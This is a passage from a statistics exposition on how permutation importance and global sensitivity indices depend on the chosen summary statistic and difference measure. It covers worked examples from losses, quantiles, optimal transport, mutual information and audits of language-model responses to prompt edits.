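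A loss-based score also depends on the choice of loss. Reyero Lobo and colleagues repeat a counterexample in which the outcome has mean $X_1$ and variance $X_2$, with the two variables independent. A model that predicts only the mean does not use $X_2$, so $X_2$ scores 0 under squared error. A model could instead return a bell curve for each case, with the correct mean and variance, and the loss could be the negative logarithm of the curve's height at the actual outcome. If $X_2$ is 1 in half of the cases and 4 in the rest, shuffling it then raises the expected loss by about 0.28. An insurer that has to hold reserves against bad years would want a score that detects variables affecting the variance.

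### Labels, probabilities and log-odds

A classification model usually returns a probability p, such as the probability that an applicant will repay. A threshold, often 0.5, turns the probability into a label. Analysts also work with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and with the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. The same change in a prediction can be large on one of these scales and small on another.

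| Probability before and after | Change of label | Fall in probability | Fall in log-odds | Rise in log loss if the true label is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 → 0.6 | no | 0.3 | 1.79 | 0.41 |
| 0.55 → 0.45 | yes | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.999 → 0.99 | no | 0.009 | 2.31 | 0.009 |

Only the second change alters the predicted label. The first is the largest in probability and log loss, and the third is the largest in log-odds. If three variables each produced a different one of these changes in most cases, the choice of scale would decide which ranked first. The sign of the change in log loss also depends on the outcome. If the true label is 0, the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the loss by 1.39.

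Labels are a sensible choice if the lender only accepts or rejects applications, because only the label then affects the applicant. If the lender also sets the interest rate according to the risk, a drop in the predicted probability of repayment from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the applicant's rate even if the loan is still accepted. Log-odds suit logistic regression, which adds up the contributions of its variables on that scale. A contribution of 1 always adds 1 to the log-odds, but it raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73 and one of 0.99 only to 0.996.

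Breiman's original permutation importance used predicted labels, so if permuting a variable reduces a correct majority from 90% of the trees to 60%, the change adds nothing to the variable's score.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, examined how much information is lost when a model's probabilities are converted into labels. They studied tests in which researchers edit one detail of a question to a language model, such as a patient's gender, and check whether the answer changes. The usual score is the flip rate, the share of questions with a changed answer, which stays the same if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85. In their experiments, scores computed from the probabilities for each question were far better at detecting effects than the flip rate and two other scores computed from the answers alone. They attribute this difference to converting probabilities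 into answers rather than to averaging, because the probability-based scores also average over many questions.

### The variance of the output

So far each case has had its own prediction or loss. An analyst can also summarise all the outputs together, for example by their variance. In the running example, the variance of $2X_1 + X_2$ is

$$4 + 1 + 2 \times 2 \times 1 \times 0.6 = 7.4$$

Shuffling either variable breaks the correlation and removes the last term, which leaves a variance of 5. Both variables therefore score 2.4, although one has twice the coefficient of the other.

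The score now measures how the two variables vary together. If they were independent, both would score 0. With a correlation of −0.6, both would score −2.4, because shuffling would raise the output's variance from 2.6 to 5. Shuffling preserves each variable's spread, so it can't show how much that spread contributes to the output's variance.

Sensitivity analysts use the variance of the output, but they measure the effect of learning a variable's value rather than destroying the information in it. Knowing $X_1$ reduces the variance from 7.4 to 0.64, a fall of 6.76. Knowing $X_2$ reduces it to 2.56, a fall of 4.84. Dividing each fall by 7.4 gives the first-order indices, 0.91 for $X_1$ and 0.65 for $X_2$. They add up to more than 1 because the variables are correlated, so each carries information about the other.

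Two analysts who both use the variance may want it for different outputs. Iooss and Lemaître use a simplified model of a river and a dyke that protects an industrial site. Its inputs include the river's flow and the dyke's height, and its outputs are the overflow in metres and the cost in millions of euros. From 100 runs, they estimated the share of each output's variance that a linear regression attributes to each input. The flow accounted for 28% of the overflow's variance and 25% of the cost's. The dyke's height accounted for 26% of the overflow's variance but 0% of the cost's.

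The dyke's height affects the cost despite its score of 0%. A higher dyke prevents floods, but above 8 metres it also costs more to build, and a straight line summarises these two opposing effects poorly. The regression explained only 70% of the variance of the cost, compared with 98% for the overflow. In an earlier screening, Iooss and Lemaître changed one input at a time and found that the dyke's height strongly influenced the cost.

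### Quantiles and failure probabilities

Engineers often care more about rare extremes of an output than about its variance. Fort, Klein and Rachdi (2013), in *New sensitivity analysis subordinated to a contrast*, give the example of an aircraft cabin whose pressure must stay above about 0.7 bar. An input may have little effect on the usual pressure but a large effect on how often the pressure falls too low. They therefore propose defining the sensitivity index according to the goal of the study.

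Their starting point is that the mean is the best single guess of an output under squared error, and that the expected squared error of this guess is the variance. The first-order index is then the fraction by which the expected penalty for guessing falls when one knows $X_j$ and can adapt the guess to it. Fort and colleagues keep this recipe but allow other penalties, which they call contrast functions:

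$$S_\psi(X_j) = \frac{\min_\theta E[\psi(f;\theta)] - E\big[\min_\theta E[\psi(f;\theta) \mid X_j]\big]}{\min_\theta E[\psi(f;\theta)]}$$

Here f is the model's output, θ is the guess, and ψ is the penalty, which has a minimum of 0 in all the cases below. Each penalty has its own best guess, and the index measures how much $X_j$ improves that guess.

The α-quantile is the value that a fraction α of the outputs do not exceed. Its penalty is

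$$\psi(f;\theta) = (f - \theta)(\alpha - \mathbf{1}_{f \le \theta})$$

where the last symbol equals 1 if the output is at most θ and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.95, a guess that is one unit too low costs 0.95 and a guess that is one unit too high costs 0.05. The best guess is therefore high enough that only 5% of the outputs exceed it.

In their first example, the output is $X_1 + X_2$. $X_1$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so it is positive, usually small and occasionally large. $X_2$ is the negative of another such variable, independent of $X_1$. The two have the same variance, so both first-order indices are 0.5. For the 95% quantile, the formulas give an expected penalty of 0.165 without any information, 0.049 if $X_1$ is known, and 0.150 if $X_2$ is known. The indices are therefore 0.70 for $X_1$ and 0.09 for $X_2$. $X_1$ has the higher index because very high outputs require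 a large $X_1$, and the output can't exceed $X_1$. For the 5% quantile, the two indices are swapped.

The choice of quantile doesn't always matter. In the running example, where all variables follow bell curves, the expected penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of the output, which is the square root of its variance. The standard deviation falls from 2.72 to 0.8 when one knows $X_1$ and to 1.6 when one knows $X_2$, so the indices are 0.71 for $X_1$ and 0.41 for $X_2$ at every quantile.

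Their last example is the Ishigami function, a standard test case in sensitivity analysis:

$$f = \sin x_1 + 7\sin^2 x_2 + 0.1x_3^4 \sin x_1$$

Each input is uniformly distributed between −π and π. The first-order indices are 0.31, 0.44 and 0. The third input gets 0 because it only multiplies $\sin x_1$, which averages to zero. But it changes the spread of the output, because the terms with $\sin x_1$ can move the output by at most 1 in either direction when $x_3$ is 0 and by up to 10.7 when $x_3$ is π. Fort and colleagues computed the quantile indices numerically and found that the third input mattered more than the second at extreme quantiles.

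For the probability that the output exceeds a limit t, the penalty is the squared difference between θ and an indicator that is 1 if the output exceeds t and 0 otherwise. The result is the ordinary first-order index of this indicator. Fort and colleagues use the example of a model that sums two independent exponential variables. With means of 1 and 3.33, the variables account for 8% and 92% of the output's variance. The probability that the sum exceeds 5 is 32%, and the indices for this event are 0.07 and 0.75. These indices don't add up to 1, even though the model is a sum, because whether a given value of one variable takes the sum past 5 depends on the other.

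Both methods rank the variables the same way in this example, but they don't always. The Ishigami function is at most 8 when $x_3$ is 0, but it can exceed 10 when $x_3$ is close to π. Knowing $x_3$ therefore helps to predict whether the output will exceed 10, even though the first-order index of $x_3$ is 0.

*Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) reports that these contrast-based indices are difficult to estimate and recommends caution with quantiles. It argues that the sensitivity of an event's occurrence is easier to interpret than that of a quantile. *Estimation of quantile oriented sensitivity indices* (2017) offers estimators for the quantile version, after rewriting it in terms of the conditional tail expectation, a risk measure equal to the average output beyond the quantile.

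Sensitivity for the same quantile can also be measured in more than one way. In 2016, Kucherenko and Song proposed averaging the squared distance between the quantile when $X_j$ is known and the overall quantile. In the example with a positive and a negative exponential variable, this gives 2.83 for $X_1$ and 1.09 for $X_2$ at the 95% quantile. $X_1$ still ranks first, but its score is now less than three times that of $X_2$, compared with more than seven times before.

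### Rankings and gaps between groups

Permutation importance works with any measure of a model's performance. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026), which applies machine learning to topology, defines permutation importance as the expected drop in a chosen metric, such as accuracy or the share of the outcome's variance that the model explains. *Assessing variable importance in survival analysis using machine learning* (2023) uses the Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes) at a fixed time. In a medical study, the choice of time can change the result, because a variable that predicts death within a month may predict survival over ten years poorly.

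Some metrics, such as the AUC (area under the curve), are not averages over cases. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher value than a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose a lender's model adds a term for the current unemployment rate to every applicant's log-odds. Replacing the rate with a constant shifts the log-odds of all applicants in a given month by the same amount. Their order stays the same, so the unemployment rate has an importance score of 0 for that month's AUC, although the predicted probabilities may now be badly wrong.

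An analyst can also apply the formula to a gap between groups, such as the difference in approval rates between men and women. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and the lender approves everyone above a certain income. 60% of the men and 40% of the women exceed it. Shuffling income across all applicants gives both groups an approval rate of 50%. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 0, so income has a score of 20 points. If the analyst instead shuffled income within each group, the gap would stay at 20 points and income would score 0.

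A score based on the gap between men and women can differ greatly from one based on accuracy. A variable with the same distribution in both groups may be essential to the predictions but contribute nothing to the gap. An auditor who wants to know where the gap comes from should therefore use it as the summary statistic.

### Text as output

A language model responds to a prompt by producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually draws each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. The variable $X_j$ may be a word or sentence in the prompt, or a fact about a patient. To score it, the analyst has to turn the response into numbers.

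One option is to summarise the output by the log-probability of a response the model has already given. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) sums the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens, and divides the total among the prompt's tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a prompt token by the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability given the full prompt to its probability without that token's information. If leaving out a word lowers the probability from 0.02 to 0.005, the word scores log 4, or 1.39.

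Log-probabilities depend on wording as well as meaning. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, point out that "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" may have different probabilities but give the same advice. Suppose an edit to the prompt lowers the first sentence's probability from 0.3 to 0.1 and raises the second's from 0.1 to 0.3. An analyst who tracks only the first sentence would see its log-probability fall by 1.10, although the two sentences' combined probability is still 0.4.

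Many commercial models also return text without probabilities. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) therefore train a second model to distinguish real pairs of prompts and responses from mismatched ones. They then train a third to select the prompt sentences that, according to the second model, best fit a given sentence of the response. The third model needs no further queries to the language model, but the quality of its selections is limited by how well the second model substitutes for the language model.

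Other researchers sample several responses to each prompt and compare their meanings using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) replaces each token of the prompt with similar words and measures how far the embedded responses move. Its sample code draws 40 responses per prompt.

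*Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on detecting ideological bias, describes a simpler statistic, the cosine similarity between the average embeddings of the two sets of responses. Averaging can hide a change in spread. For example, if hidden instructions made half of the responses argue strongly for a policy and half strongly against it, their average embedding might stay close to that of neutral responses.

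Rauba and colleagues use similarities between pairs of responses. They sample equal numbers of responses to the original and the altered prompt, then compute the cosine similarity of every pair within the original set and every pair with one response from each set. If the alteration has no effect, the two collections of similarities should have similar distributions. They measure the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal.

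Because the responses are random, the divergence is rarely zero even if the alteration does nothing. To allow for this, Rauba and colleagues pool all the responses, split them at random into two new sets and repeat the calculation many times. The p-value is roughly the share of random splits with a divergence at least as large as the original. A small p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce a divergence that large.

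In their main experiment, they asked nine models a healthcare question and then added an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" in front of it. They expected four medical roles (doctor, nurse, medical practitioner and medical supervisor) to leave the responses unchanged and four other roles (comedian, robot from the future, child and reviewer for an AI conference) to change them. The table shows the number of roles with a p-value below 0.05.

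| Model | Medical roles with a significant shift (of 4) | Other roles with a significant shift (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 0 |
| SmolLM-135M | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 0 |
| MagicPrompt | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1 |

For GPT-4, the comedian had the largest effect, at 0.32, while the medical roles had scores between 0.20 and 0.25 that were not significant. The instruction to act as a robot scored 0.15. Gemma-2-9B showed the reverse of the expected pattern, with a significant score of 0.41 for the doctor and a non-significant 0.23 for the comedian.

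Rauba and colleagues conclude that larger models respond to roles as expected and that smaller models are less robust, but their results only partly support this. Llama-3.1-8B, which they count among the smaller models, did as well as GPT-3.5 and slightly better than GPT-4. Phi-3-mini and MagicPrompt showed no significant shift for any role, which may mean that they ignored the instruction or their responses varied too much for the test to detect a change. Rauba and colleagues do not state how many responses they sampled per prompt, although they note that larger samples would make the estimates more precise. With 72 tests at this threshold, one would expect three or four significant results by chance.

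Whether a role has a significant effect depends heavily on the embedding model. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, no medical role had a significant effect on GPT-3.5's responses. When Rauba and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other embedding models, all eight roles had significant effects each time. The effects of the medical roles were still small, from 0.02 to 0.09, compared with 0.35 to 0.48 for the child role, so the ranking of the strongest roles is fairly stable.

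They also tried BLEU, an older measure that counts shared words and phrases. The role of nurse scored 0.40 with BLEU, which was highly significant, and 0.20 with the original embedding, which was not significant. This suggests that the wording changed more than the meaning, and they advise against such measures. Scores also varied with the length of the prompt. The role of medical practitioner scored 0.45 at 600 tokens and 0.18 at 900, and no role had a significant effect at 800 tokens or more.

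A significant shift shows that the responses changed, but not that the intended variable caused the change, because any edit to a prompt also changes its wording. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) warns that standard tests on embedded responses can detect differences between prompts that a user considers equivalent. It proposes testing a new prompt against a set of such prompts instead of a single one.

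Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%. The difference between the two rates was too small to distinguish from chance. They then re-examined an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical decisions. With a baseline of paraphrases that altered a similar share of the words, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Using the same method, they did find a clear gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from short biographies.

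## How the change is measured

Even if the function d is a simple difference between two values of the summary statistic, the score depends on whether that difference is signed, absolute or squared.

### Signed, absolute and squared differences

Shuffling $X_1$ in the model $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ changes the prediction by $2(\tilde{X}_1 - X_1)$, which has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 8. Shuffling $X_2$ instead gives a change with variance 2. In both cases, the mean absolute change is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ (about 0.80) times the standard deviation.

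| Difference in predictions | Score of $X_1$ | Score of $X_2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0 | 0 | none |
| Absolute | 2.26 | 1.13 | 2 to 1 |
| Squared | 8 | 2 | 4 to 1 |

The absolute difference has the same unit as the output. If a model predicts house prices in pounds, the absolute score is the average number of pounds by which shuffling changes a prediction, while the squared score is in squared pounds. Taking the square root of the squared scores gives 2.83 and 1.41, which restores the unit and the ratio of 2 to 1.

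Squaring the changes in a model's output before averaging them gives more weight to rare, large changes, and taking the root of the average doesn't undo this. Suppose a lender's model adds up points. It subtracts 5 points for a past bankruptcy, which 5% of applicants have, and adds 2 for owning a home, which half of them do. Shuffling changes the bankruptcy entry of 9.5% of applicants and the home entry of 50%. Home ownership then ranks first by mean absolute change (1, against 0.48 for bankruptcy), but bankruptcy ranks first by mean squared change (2.38, against 2 for home ownership).

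When the summary statistic is a loss, the sign of a change instead shows whether shuffling made a prediction worse or better. In the earlier model $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ for the outcome $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, the irrelevant $X_2$ scored 0 because the increases and decreases in squared error cancel out. The absolute changes average 0.95, which wrongly suggests that $X_2$ helps the model to predict. Measuring a variable's contribution to accuracy therefore requires keeping the sign.

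### Elementary effects

Engineers encountered the problem of cancelling signs in the elementary effects method, which Max Morris published in 1991. They use it to find the unimportant inputs of simulations that have many inputs and take a long time to run. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, define the elementary effect of an input as

$$EE_j = \frac{f(x_1, \ldots, x_j + \Delta, \ldots, x_d) - f(x_1, \ldots, x_d)}{\Delta}$$

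where each of the d inputs runs from 0 to 1 and can take only a few evenly spaced values. The analyst starts at a random point, moves one input by the step Δ and runs the model again. The input stays at its new value while the analyst moves the next one, until every input has moved once. Such a path takes d + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect per input. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), a study of a simulator of human physiology, uses four values per input, a step of 2/3 and 20 paths. With seven inputs, this takes 160 runs.

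Morris summarised an input's elementary effects by their mean and standard deviation. The mean was supposed to show the input's overall influence, and the standard deviation to show whether its effect is non-linear or depends on other inputs. To see how the mean can fail, take the model

$$f = 4(x_1 - 0.5)^2 + x_2$$

with the same four values and step. Moving $x_1$ from 0 to 2/3 lowers the output by 0.89, an elementary effect of −1.33. Moving it from 1/3 to 1 raises the output by 0.89, an effect of +1.33. The effect of $x_2$ is always 1. The signed means are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ looks irrelevant.

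In 2007 Campolongo and colleagues proposed averaging the absolute values instead, which gives 1.33 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$ and reverses the ranking. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* uses this absolute mean as its measure of importance. $x_1$ would also have stood out in Morris's original pair of numbers, because the standard deviation of its effects is 1.33, while that of $x_2$ is 0, so the signed mean is misleading only when read alone. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) points out that analysts still compute the standard deviation from the signed effects. The signed mean is also worth keeping, because if it has the same magnitude as the absolute mean, all the observed effects went in the same direction.

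*A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) combines the absolute mean and the standard deviation by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. This gives 1.89 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. Using the signed mean instead would give the root mean square effect, which is 1.33 for $x_1$. The combined measure is higher because the size of effects with changing signs adds to both the absolute mean and the standard deviation.

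Taking absolute values doesn't help if the step misses the effect. For example, the function $\sin(3\pi x)$ has a period of 2/3, so a step of 2/3 always returns it to the same value, and every elementary effect is 0. Kucherenko and Iooss criticise the method for missing features much smaller than its step. They recommend letting the step shrink towards zero, which turns elementary effects into derivatives, and averaging the squared derivatives over the whole range of the inputs.

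Kucherenko and Iooss regard the mean squared and the mean absolute derivative as equivalent in practice, since the same computation gives both and each limits the size of the other. The mean absolute derivative can't exceed the square root of the mean squared derivative, and the mean squared derivative can't exceed the mean absolute derivative times the steepest slope. If no slope is extreme, these limits show that both measures are small for an unimportant input, but they don't guarantee that both rank the inputs in the same order. For example, an input with a slope of 10 over 5% of its range and 0 elsewhere scores 0.5 on the absolute measure and 5 on the squared one, while an input with a constant slope of 1 scores 1 on both.

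### Subtracting losses or dividing them

In the running example, shuffling $X_1$ raises the expected squared error from 1 to 9, a difference of 8 and a ratio of 9. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define model reliance as the ratio and discuss the difference as an alternative. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the variable for its accuracy, and a ratio of 2 means shuffling the variable doubles the model's loss.

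The two versions respond differently to noise. If the variance of the noise in Y rises from 1 to 4, all the expected losses rise by 3.

| Noise variance | Loss before shuffling | Loss after shuffling $X_1$ | Loss after shuffling $X_2$ | Differences | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 3 | 8 and 2 | 9 and 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 6 | 8 and 2 | 3 and 1.5 |

The model is the same in both rows and uses its variables in the same way. The ratios fall only because more of the outcome is now unpredictable. At a noise variance of 0.01 the ratios are 801 and 201, and without any noise they are undefined.

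Choosing between the ratio and the difference can't affect how variables rank within a single model, because each ratio equals 1 plus the difference divided by the same original loss. The choice matters when comparing different models or datasets. A lender that wants to know how much its prediction error would increase if it lost a variable should use the difference. Fisher and colleagues chose the ratio so that scores would be comparable whatever the scale of the outcome. Recording an outcome in pence instead of pounds multiplies a difference in squared errors by 10,000 but leaves the ratio unchanged.

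In one example, a model predicts the risk scores that COMPAS gave to defendants in Broward County, Florida. Shuffling race and sex together multiplied the model's squared error by 1.09. Shuffling age, the number of prior offences and whether the charge was a felony multiplied it by 2.78. A reader can understand these ratios without knowing how COMPAS scales its scores.

Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the difference is more stable than the ratio when the original loss is small, and suggest dividing it by the variance of the outcome to make it easier to interpret. In the running example, the resulting scores are 0.95 and 0.24 at a noise variance of 1, and 0.70 and 0.18 at a noise variance of 4. Noise lowers these scores much less than it lowers the ratios.

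A ratio below 1 corresponds to a negative difference. If the outcome is $X_1 + \varepsilon$ and the model is $-0.5x_1$, shuffling lowers the expected squared error from 3.25 to 2.25, a ratio of 0.69. Fisher and colleagues show that, in many cases, when a model has a ratio below 1, another model with a ratio of exactly 1 performs at least as well. In this example, a model that always predicts 0 has a ratio of 1 and an expected squared error of 2.

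The term "permutation importance" is used for both the ratio of the loss after permutation to the loss before it and the difference between the two. Breiman's percentage increase in the error rate is the ratio minus 1, times 100. *Explaining classifiers with measures of statistical association* (Borgonovo, Ghidini and colleagues, 2023) also uses a ratio, while *midr* (2025), which presents a software package for interpreting black boxes, allows either. A published score of 1.5 could therefore mean that the loss rose by half or that it rose by 1.5 units.

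### Scores that are not expected differences

The ratio of two average losses does not literally fit Ghidini's formula, which compares two values of the summary statistic and then averages the results. Averaging before comparing gives the same answer for subtraction, but not for division. When shuffling raises one case's squared error from 0.09 to 9.61, the ratio is 107, and when it lowers the error to 0.01, the ratio is 0.11. In the running example, the ratio of the averages is 9, but the average of the individual ratios is infinite because the original error can be arbitrarily close to 0.

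The formula gives 9 only if the summary statistic is the average loss over all cases. The function d then divides one fixed number by another, so the outer expectation has no effect.

A change in AUC raises a similar problem because AUC depends on how the model orders the cases, so it isn't defined for a single case. But one can still write the change as an expected difference by taking pairs of one positive and one negative case, comparing whether the model ranks each pair correctly before and after the perturbation, and averaging over the pairs. One can't write a ratio of averages this way unless d itself contains the average loss.

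Ghidini presents her formula as only one possible definition, so extending it this way does not contradict her, but it makes the statistical guarantees less direct. The law of large numbers applies to each average loss separately, and their ratio converges only if the original loss is not zero. Fisher and colleagues note that standard results give the variance of the estimated difference directly, while the variance of the ratio requires an additional approximation.

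### Comparing whole distributions

An analyst can also compare the output's entire distribution with its distribution when $X_j$ is known. This supplies information about $X_j$ instead of destroying it. Borgonovo and colleagues define the score as

$$\xi_j = E\big[\zeta(P_Y, P_{Y|X_j})\big]$$

Here $P_Y$ is the distribution of the output when nothing is known about the inputs, and $P_{Y|X_j}$ is its distribution given the value of $X_j$. The expectation is over the values of $X_j$. The output may be the model's prediction or the actual outcome, and the Xi-method compares the scores for the two. The separation measure ζ is never negative, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are equal. In Ghidini's formula, the distributions are the summary statistics and ζ is d.

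The worked example has two independent inputs, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a label that is 1 if $X_1 + X_2$ is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. Before either input is known, each label has probability 1/2. If $X_1 = x$, the label is 1 when $X_2$ is at least $1 - x$, which has probability $x$. Learning $X_1$ therefore changes the probability of label 1 from 1/2 to $x$ and the probability of label 0 from 1/2 to $1 - x$.

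They measure the separation in three ways. The 1-norm adds the absolute changes in the probabilities, the 2-norm adds their squares, and their version of the Kuiper distance subtracts the smallest signed change from the largest. Averaging over x gives

$$\xi^{1} = \int_0^1 |1 - 2x|\,dx = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \xi^{2} = \int_0^1 2\left(x - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 dx = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \xi^{KU} = \int_0^1 |1 - 2x|\,dx = \frac{1}{2}$$

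and $X_2$ has the same scores by symmetry. The 1-norm and the Kuiper distance always agree when there are two labels, because one probability rises by as much as the other falls.

The three measures can differ when there are more than two labels. Suppose that four labels each have probability 0.25, and that learning $X_j$ moves a probability of 0.1 from one label to another. The 1-norm is 0.2, the 2-norm 0.02 and the Kuiper distance 0.2. If two labels instead lose 0.05 each and the other two gain 0.05 each, the 1-norm is still 0.2, but the 2-norm and the Kuiper distance fall by half, to 0.01 and 0.1. The 1-norm depends on the total probability that moves, while the other two give more weight to changes concentrated on a few labels.

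The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the sum of $q \log(q/p)$ over the labels, where $p$ is a label's original probability and $q$ is its probability given $X_j$. Its average over $X_j$ is the mutual information between the variable and the output, a standard measure of how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. In the example, the mutual information is log 2 − 1/2, or about 0.19.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is not symmetric, and *Global Sensitivity Analysis with Dependence Measures* (Da Veiga, 2013) lists both directions as options. Swapping p and q raises the score in the example from 0.19 to 0.31. The swapped version is infinite for any value of $X_j$ that rules out a label, whereas the mutual information stays finite. Anyone who reports a Kullback–Leibler score therefore has to state the direction.

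### Distances between numerical outputs

If the output is a number, a score can also take account of order and distance. The Cramér–von Mises distance compares cumulative distributions, which give the probability that the output is at most y:

$$\xi_j^{CvM} = E\left[\int \big(F_Y(y) - F_{Y|X_j}(y)\big)^2 \, dF_Y(y)\right]$$

This measure averages the squared gap between the two curves over the values that the output takes. It depends on the order of the outputs but not on how far apart they are. Borgonovo and colleagues point out that this makes it unsuitable for labels with no natural order, such as cat, rabbit and tiger.

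Optimal transport does measure how far apart outputs are. It treats one distribution as a pile of sand and finds the cheapest way to rearrange it into the other. Chiani, Borgonovo and colleagues (2025), in *gsaot*, present software for scores of this kind. If the cost of moving a unit of probability is the squared distance, the total cost for a numerical output has three parts:

$$K(P, P') = (m - m')^2 + (\sigma - \sigma')^2 + \Gamma$$

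The first part is the squared difference between the means, the second is the squared difference between the standard deviations, and the third, Γ, is never negative and covers the remaining differences in shape. Chiani and colleagues divide the average cost by its largest possible value, which is twice the output's variance. The score then lies between 0 and 1, and reaches 1 only if the variable completely determines the output.

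In the running example, all the distributions are bell curves, so Γ is 0. Learning $X_1$ lowers the standard deviation of the output from 2.72 to 0.8. The score of $X_1$ is 0.71, of which 0.46 comes from the means and 0.25 from the standard deviations. The score of $X_2$ is 0.41. The quantile indices of Fort and colleagues have the same values, because for bell curves both measures equal the relative fall in the standard deviation.

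Whether the measure should reflect how far probability moves depends on the application. Suppose that learning a variable moves a probability of 0.1 from a predicted price of £100 to one of £101. The 1-norm of the change is 0.2, and it would also be 0.2 if the probability moved to £200. The transport cost, using squared distance, would be 0.1 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

### Rescaling the output

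Many price models predict the logarithm of the price, and analysts then convert the predictions back to pounds. This conversion changes some importance scores but not others. If the output $f$ in the running example is the logarithm of the price, the price is $e^f$.

| Score | $X_1$, output f | $X_2$, output f | $X_1$, output $e^f$ | $X_2$, output $e^f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
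| Optimal transport | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.995 | 0.953 |
| Mutual information | 1.22 | 0.53 | 1.22 | 0.53 |
| Cramér–von Mises | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The price has a few enormous values, which dominate its variance and occur almost only when both inputs are high. Knowing $X_2$ alone therefore explains little of this variance, and its first-order index falls to 0.08. But the transport scores rise, because for most values of either variable the enormous prices become very unlikely, and moving their probability to lower prices adds a lot to the score. Changing the units, such as from pounds to pence, affects neither kind of score.

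Da Veiga points out that any smooth, invertible transformation leaves both mutual information and the 1-norm between probability densities unchanged. He considers this a major advantage over variance-based indices. The Cramér–von Mises score is also unchanged, because the transformation preserves the order of the outputs. A 2-norm between densities changes even when only the units change.

Whether the stability is an advantage depends on what the analyst wants to know. An analyst who only wants to find the variables that are most informative about the price should get the same answer for the price and its logarithm. An insurer that has to pay claims in pounds may care about the few very large values in particular, and would find a score that ignores their size less useful.

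### What a score of zero means

A signed average can be 0 because positive and negative changes cancel. A separation measure is never negative, so its average can be 0 only if the separation is 0 for practically every value of $X_j$. The output then has the same distribution whatever the value of $X_j$, which is the definition of independence. Conversely, if the output is independent of $X_j$, the score is 0. Borgonovo and colleagues call this equivalence the zero-independence property.

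Scores that compare only means can be 0 even when the output depends on the variable. Da Veiga shows that the average squared difference between the output's mean and its mean given $X_j$ is the first-order index before division by the output's variance. For the model $f = x_1x_2$ with independent standard normal inputs, this average is 0 for both variables. Given $X_1 = x$, the output is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $|x|$, so learning $X_1$ changes its spread but not its mean.

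But knowing $X_1$ does change the distribution of the output. Without any information, the output lies more than 2 units from 0 with a probability of about 6%. If $X_1$ is 2, the probability is 32%, and if $X_1$ is 0.5, it is less than 0.01%. In the optimal-transport score, the differences in standard deviation contribute 0.20, the differences in mean contribute 0, and the differences in shape add a further amount.

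*Kernel-based Global Sensitivity Analysis Obtained from a Single Data Set* (Barr and Rabitz, 2022) describes a family of scores that includes both kinds. The analyst chooses a kernel, a function $k(y, y')$ that measures the similarity of two outputs. The squared distance between two distributions is the average similarity within the first plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. The choice of kernel determines which features of the distribution affect the score. With $k = yy'$, the distance depends only on the means, and the score is the first-order index, which is 0 for both variables in the product example. With $k = e^{-(y-y')^2/2}$, both variables score 0.15. This second kernel is characteristic, meaning the distance is 0 only when the distributions are equal.

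Changing a measure to make it faster to compute can also remove its zero-independence property. Chiani and colleagues offer a version of optimal transport with a penalty that speeds up the calculation, but this version gives a positive value even for two identical distributions. Independent variables then score above 0, and some dependent variables can have the same score as independent ones. The problem shrinks as the analyst reduces the penalty.

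A variable that the model uses can score 0 even on a true separation measure. Suppose a model returns the label 1 if two independent standard normal inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, have the same sign, and 0 if they don't. Each label has probability 1/2 whatever the value of $X_1$, so $X_1$ is independent of the label and scores 0 on every separation measure, as does $X_2$. Yet shuffling $X_1$ changes the label in half of the cases. Scoring the two variables as a group reveals their influence, because together they determine the label, and their joint score on the 1-norm is 1.

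## What the average runs over

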